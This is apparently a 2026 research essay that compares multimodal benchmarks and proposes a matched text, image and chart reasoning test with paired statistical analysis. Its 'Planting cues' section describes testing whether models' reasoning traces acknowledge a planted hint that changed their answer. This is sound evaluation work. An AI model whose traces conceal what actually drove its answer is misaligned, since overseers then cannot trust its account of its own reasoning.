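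5. Room to improve: the best models of late 2026 score well below the maximum. If a model scores 98% from images, it can score at most 2 points higher from text, so the test can't show how much text really helps. Scores near zero hide a gap too.
6. Private or fresh items: models are unlikely to have trained on them. Leaked questions usually circulate as text, so they can raise the text score more than the image score.

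REST, MathVerse and XModBench compare modalities, while MME-CoT and the MMAR rubrics grade reasoning traces. MMMU-Pro and MathVista are older sets of academic and mathematical questions with images. EMMA (2025) covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding, and excludes questions that models could answer from the text and a caption. OMIBench (2026) has olympiad problems that spread the evidence over several images, with solutions written out by people.

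The three newest candidates date from the second half of 2026. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about laboratory images. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent test (MKA) consists of office tasks that depend on visual files. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tests what people infer from a scene at a glance.

In the table, a question mark means the evidence is unclear or out of date. Percentages are top scores, which benchmarks calculate in different ways.

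| Benchmark | Matched versions | Steps or rubric | Needs image or sound | Checkable answers | Room to improve | Private or fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No, saturated (91%) | No |
| MathVista | No | No | Partly | Yes | No, saturated (87% in 2025) | No |
| EMMA | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| OMIBench | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| REST | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
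| MathVerse | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | ? | No |
| XModBench | Yes | No | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| MME-CoT | No | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| MMAR with rubrics | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Partly (77%) | No |
| VIALS | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes (64%) | Yes |
| MKA | No | For the finished work | Yes | Partly | Yes (57%) | Yes |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | No | For the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes (55%) | Yes |

### Academic questions that have become too easy

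MMMU-Pro was once a natural choice. According to LLM Stats' *MMMU-Pro*, the benchmark filters out questions that models could answer from text alone, adds more answer options and includes a version with the whole question inside the image. That version moves the words but keeps the original picture, so it doesn't provide a text equivalent of the problem.

The best models now score about 90% on MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.6%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have leveled off. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 87.5% on the same list, so later models have added only about 3 points. On the original MMMU, human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6%.

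Scores from different sites are not interchangeable. LLM Stats gives GPT-5.4 a score of 81.2%, while Vals AI gives it 87.5%. Vals AI uses a version with four options per question, which makes a correct guess more likely and may explain some of the difference. On Vals AI, Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. A fault in the run or in answer extraction seems a more likely cause than a lack of ability. If a similar fault affected only one version in a comparison of modalities, it would look like a very large gap between them.

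MathVista reached this point earlier. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8% on it in 2025, above the human score of 60.3% in the original study. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models take only months to saturate evaluations that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

Saturated benchmarks can still be useful as templates for new problems. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* points out that images in MMMU and MathVista mostly supply facts that someone could write out in words, and that the difficulty comes from reasoning about those facts. Test designers could keep such a problem's structure, change its numbers and add steps, which would make it harder to solve without making it harder to read.

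### Laboratory images and different ways of inspecting them

VIALS has 161 questions about images that scientists work with, such as gels, cell counts, maps of circular DNA molecules and evolutionary trees. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues at the company Handshake AI recruited 31 specialists to write and review the questions. At least one other specialist answered each question without seeing the reference answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the specialists agreed or later reached a consensus. They also checked that the questions were not already online.

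The answers are short, which makes grading reliable. When GPT-5-mini compared each reply with the reference answer, it agreed with human graders on 99.9% of 4,685 replies. But the benchmark grades only the final answer, so it provides no reference steps.

In the original tests, models received only the images and the question. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, at 26.5%. A model judge attributed 83% to 93% of each model's errors to misreading or misinterpreting the image, such as miscounting cells or choosing the wrong lane of a gel. Arithmetic and similar errors made up at most 10.7%.

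Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested newer models on the same questions and let them run code and enlarge or crop the images. Each model attempted every question three times, and a question counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 of the 161 questions, or 64%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. By the same measure, the best models in the original tests had solved fewer than 17%. The tools changed as well as the models, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone.

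Requiring a model to answer each question correctly three times distinguishes reliability from luck. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times, compared with 63% for Astra.

Models also reached similar scores in very different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Artificial Analysis describes three attempts at one question, in which a model has to use the scale at the side of a gel to estimate the molecular weight of a faint protein spot.

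| Model | Turns | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image once and looked | 40–50 kDa (right) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured pixel positions and calculated about 48.7 kDa | 40–50 kDa (right) |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Checked the area repeatedly, with 20 image views | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |

Grok apparently used the position of the printed label beside the spot, which is at about 53 kDa, instead of that of the spot itself. Its long inspection didn't correct that mistake.

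Tools complicate a comparison between text and images. When Claude's code measured the gel, it printed the results as numbers, so after that the model was working partly from text. A cross-modal test should run its main comparison without tools and treat tool use as a separate condition. It should also keep a record of tool calls, because two models with the same score may have used different methods.

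### Office work with visual files

*Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's test of how AI agents reason across visually complex tasks. Its 200 private tasks come from ten fields, including construction, healthcare and law. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each task would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. Tasks come with an average of 7.3 files, such as floor plans, scans and spreadsheets, and most require the agent to produce a finished file, such as a report or a slide deck.

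Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) has about 70 yes-or-no criteria per task, written by experts. Factual accuracy carries 75% of the weight and visual design 25%. The criteria are divided into "Regression" criteria, which models should already meet, and harder "Climb" criteria, which separate the strongest models. The main score is the weighted share of Climb criteria met.

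| Model | Climb criteria | Overall score in Google's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53% | 71.0% |

The overall scores are probably higher because they include the easier criteria. According to Rijo, Google's researchers consider the top three models statistically tied. A model can earn partial credit on every task, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that it completed 57% of them.

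MKA would be a poor basis for a matched test, even though its tasks are private and require the visual files, two areas where many benchmarks are weak. Converting a set of architectural drawings into equivalent text would mean doing much of the model's work for it, and outsiders can't see the tasks. Grading is based on the finished work, so it shows little about how the model reasoned. The grader is also a model, GPT-6 Luna, and judging a slide deck on 70 items leaves more room for error than checking one short answer.

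The division of criteria is worth copying, though. In a rubric for reasoning traces, one group of criteria could cover basic facts, such as the values of the shop's two bars, and another could cover the harder inferences. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether a gap between modalities begins with the facts or appears only in the inferences.

### Questions that text would give away

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, from the data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian, has 288 questions about images and 234 about videos. Each question is meant to be answerable by any attentive adult but to require an inference beyond what the picture shows. Of the 3,466 questions written, 522 passed three rounds of review.

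People scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra was the top model in the original results with 53.6%, but Scale Labs, Scale AI's leaderboard site, now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. Both model scores have margins of error of about 4 points, so the order of the two is uncertain.

One question shows a diver and a black fish above some coral and asks whether the diver can see the fish. GPT-6 Astra answered that the line of sight was clear, but the fish is behind the diver, who is swimming the other way. A text version would have to describe both positions, and saying that the fish is behind the diver almost answers the question. Without that detail, the question would be impossible to answer. The benchmark therefore measures something current models do badly, but it can't show how much better they would do from text.

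The paper attributes 53% of failures to misperceiving what is visible, 41% to missing what the scene implies and 5% to faulty reasoning. These shares are weak evidence about reasoning traces because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged about 40 tokens, and a short wrong answer about the fish doesn't show whether the model misjudged the diver's direction or saw it correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

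GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the images, but in that run it was instructed not to guess and to admit when it lacked information. Otherwise, it might have guessed more often and scored higher, though probably not by much, because the questions are open-ended.

The grading method is more worth copying. The judge compares each answer with written criteria and never sees the image. When judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded the same answers, each pair agreed on more than 95% of them.

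Tools had a large effect here too. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3% with OpenAI's equivalent, Codex.

### Other possible sources of problems

A small set of puzzles in *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) may be the best new starting point for matched versions. The paper collects 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests. For 209 of them, it provides text descriptions, checked by people, that say what the puzzle shows without stating its rule. Leaving out the rule keeps the descriptions fair, because finding it is the reasoning that the puzzles test.

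Several other benchmarks could supply difficult questions. HLE-Diamond, a revised selection from the expert test Humanity's Last Exam, includes 272 questions with an image, according to Artificial Analysis. The top score on Scale Labs is 60.6%. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers 1,505 questions about everyday scenes in which seeing and inferring are tightly connected, which would make equivalent text versions hard to write. AudioMultiChallenge covers spoken dialogue, and its best score is 60.4%.

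Scale Labs also describes VISTA, a private set of 758 questions about images, each with a rubric. Its makers designed every question to be difficult for at least one leading model. This keeps scores low, but it would bias a comparison with text. If designers pick questions because a model failed on the image, the image score will be too low relative to the text score.

### Choosing the problems

Most parts of the design proposed below come from published tests, but their combination, their order and the sample sizes are new.

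The test would start with 500 problems that a program generates from data. In the shop example, the program would store sales of 40 and 50 and use them to produce the chart, the text and the correct answer. The same method works for function graphs, networks, evolutionary trees and maps of DNA molecules. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues used scientific software to draw some of their trees and maps, and specialists confirmed that these looked realistic. Designers could generate new numbers for each edition of the test, so models could not have memorized the answers.

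Each problem would take several steps to solve and have a numerical answer, which is harder to guess than one of four options. The program could write the reference steps, and people would add other valid methods, including some that are natural in only one modality, such as counting gridlines.

Designers should not choose problems by whether the tested model can solve them from text. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem, whether it is given as text or as an image. If designers keep only the problems it solved in one text run and count that run as the text score, the model gets 100% on text and about 80% on a new image run. The 20-point gap would come entirely from the selection. Designers could instead set the difficulty by the number of steps, or try the problems on models that aren't part of the comparison.

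### Making the matched versions

Every problem would have three versions, with the data given as a typed list, as a picture of that list, and as a chart or diagram. Comparing the first two would show the effect of putting words in an image, and comparing the last two would show the effect of having to interpret a drawing. Problems with only a few numbers could also have a spoken version.

The text should contain only the data. "2024: 40 units; 2025: 50 units" is a fair equivalent of the shop's chart, but "sales rose by 10 units" already includes the result of one reasoning step. The chart has to provide the same data as the text. A bar for 50 units should end exactly on a gridline, or the answer key should accept a range of readings. A group of people would solve a sample of each version, with nobody seeing the same problem twice. If they do much worse with the charts, the versions are not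 equally clear.

Every version would use the same request for step-by-step reasoning, set the same token limit and require a written reply. Designers would test the instruction both before and after the problem, since its position alone can change a score. Running each version three times would show how much answers vary by chance.

### Adding the controls

In the transcription control, the model would list the chart's data without seeing the question, then solve the problem from that list in a separate run. A program could compare the list with the stored data and catch errors such as a bar read as 48 instead of 50, even when the final answer was right.

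The image-free control would use the original prompt with only the image removed and no warning that it was missing. Designers should remove only problems that models repeatedly solve without the image, whereas B-Clean removes a question after a single correct answer.

As a third control, the program could change the data, redraw the chart and update the typed list to match. This would show whether the model's answer changes with the chart.

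### Scoring traces without showing the modality

If a trace's wording reveals that it came from a chart, a judge may grade it more leniently or be quicker to mark steps as misreadings. To prevent this, a program would replace phrases such as "the chart shows" and "the list gives" with "the data show" before grading. For every trace, the judge would receive the stored data and reference steps, but no image. It would grade traces from all versions in random order.

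This may not hide the modality completely, because a trace that mentions gridlines, for example, clearly came from a chart. Designers could measure the problem by asking the judge to guess each trace's modality. If it guesses correctly much more than half the time in a text-and-chart comparison, the judge isn't blind to modality, and people should grade a larger sample.

The judge would give separate scores for grounding and for whether each step follows from the ones before it. People would label a sample from every version so designers could correct for the judge's errors in each modality.

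### Planting cues

Testing faithfulness needs separate runs, because adding a cue changes the problem. The same cue, such as the sentence "I think the answer is 60%", would appear as typed text in one run and inside the image in another. Runs without the cue would show how often the model gives that answer anyway. The designers would also ask the model to report any such sentence it sees, to check that it can read the one in the image.

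For each modality, the results should include how often the cue changed the answer and how often the trace acknowledged the cue in those cases. The acknowledgment rate can be imprecise even in a large test. If a cue changes the answer to 100 of the 500 problems and half of those traces acknowledge the cue, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about ±10 percentage points. Detecting a small difference between typed and pictured cues would take more problems or a stronger cue.

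### Reporting paired differences

The model attempts the same problems in each version, so the results should report how it did on each pair. Suppose one run of the typed and chart versions gives these counts.

| | Solved from chart | Not solved from chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from text | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Not solved from text | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

The model scores 80% from text and 75% from charts. Only the 55 problems with different outcomes affect the gap. If *b* is the number solved only from text, *c* the number solved only from charts and *n* the number of pairs, then:

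gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (40 − 15) ÷ 500 = 5.0 points

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(55 − 1.25) ÷ 500 = 1.47 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, each way, so the gap is probably between 2.1 and 7.9 points. If neither version were easier, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen about once in a thousand tests.

Treating the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of problems would give an interval of about ±5.2 points, which includes zero, so the same data would seem inconclusive. Pairing narrows the interval because most problems are easy or hard for the model in both versions, and the calculation removes that shared difficulty.

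This gap would be hard to detect with smaller benchmarks. With the same proportions, the interval would be about ±5.1 points for the 161 questions in VIALS and ±4.4 for the 209 matched puzzles in VRIQ. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 4,100 pairs. These figures assume the problems are independent. If five questions share a chart, misreading it can make all five answers wrong, so the analysis should group questions by chart.

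Some of the 55 differences would also appear between two runs of the typed version. If 25 problems change outcome from one typed run to the next, nearly half of the apparent inconsistency could be ordinary variation. If researchers run each version several times, they can subtract each problem's average score on charts from its average on text, then use the spread of those differences to calculate the interval.

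The same method works for traces. Among the 360 problems solved in both versions, researchers could count how many have a fully valid trace only in the text version and how many only in the chart version. Differences in accuracy don't distort this comparison, but it leaves out the problems on which the chart caused a wrong answer, so researchers should report results for all 500 alongside it. With separate scores for answers, steps, grounding and cues, some difference is likely to look significant by chance, so researchers should name their main comparison before they run the test.
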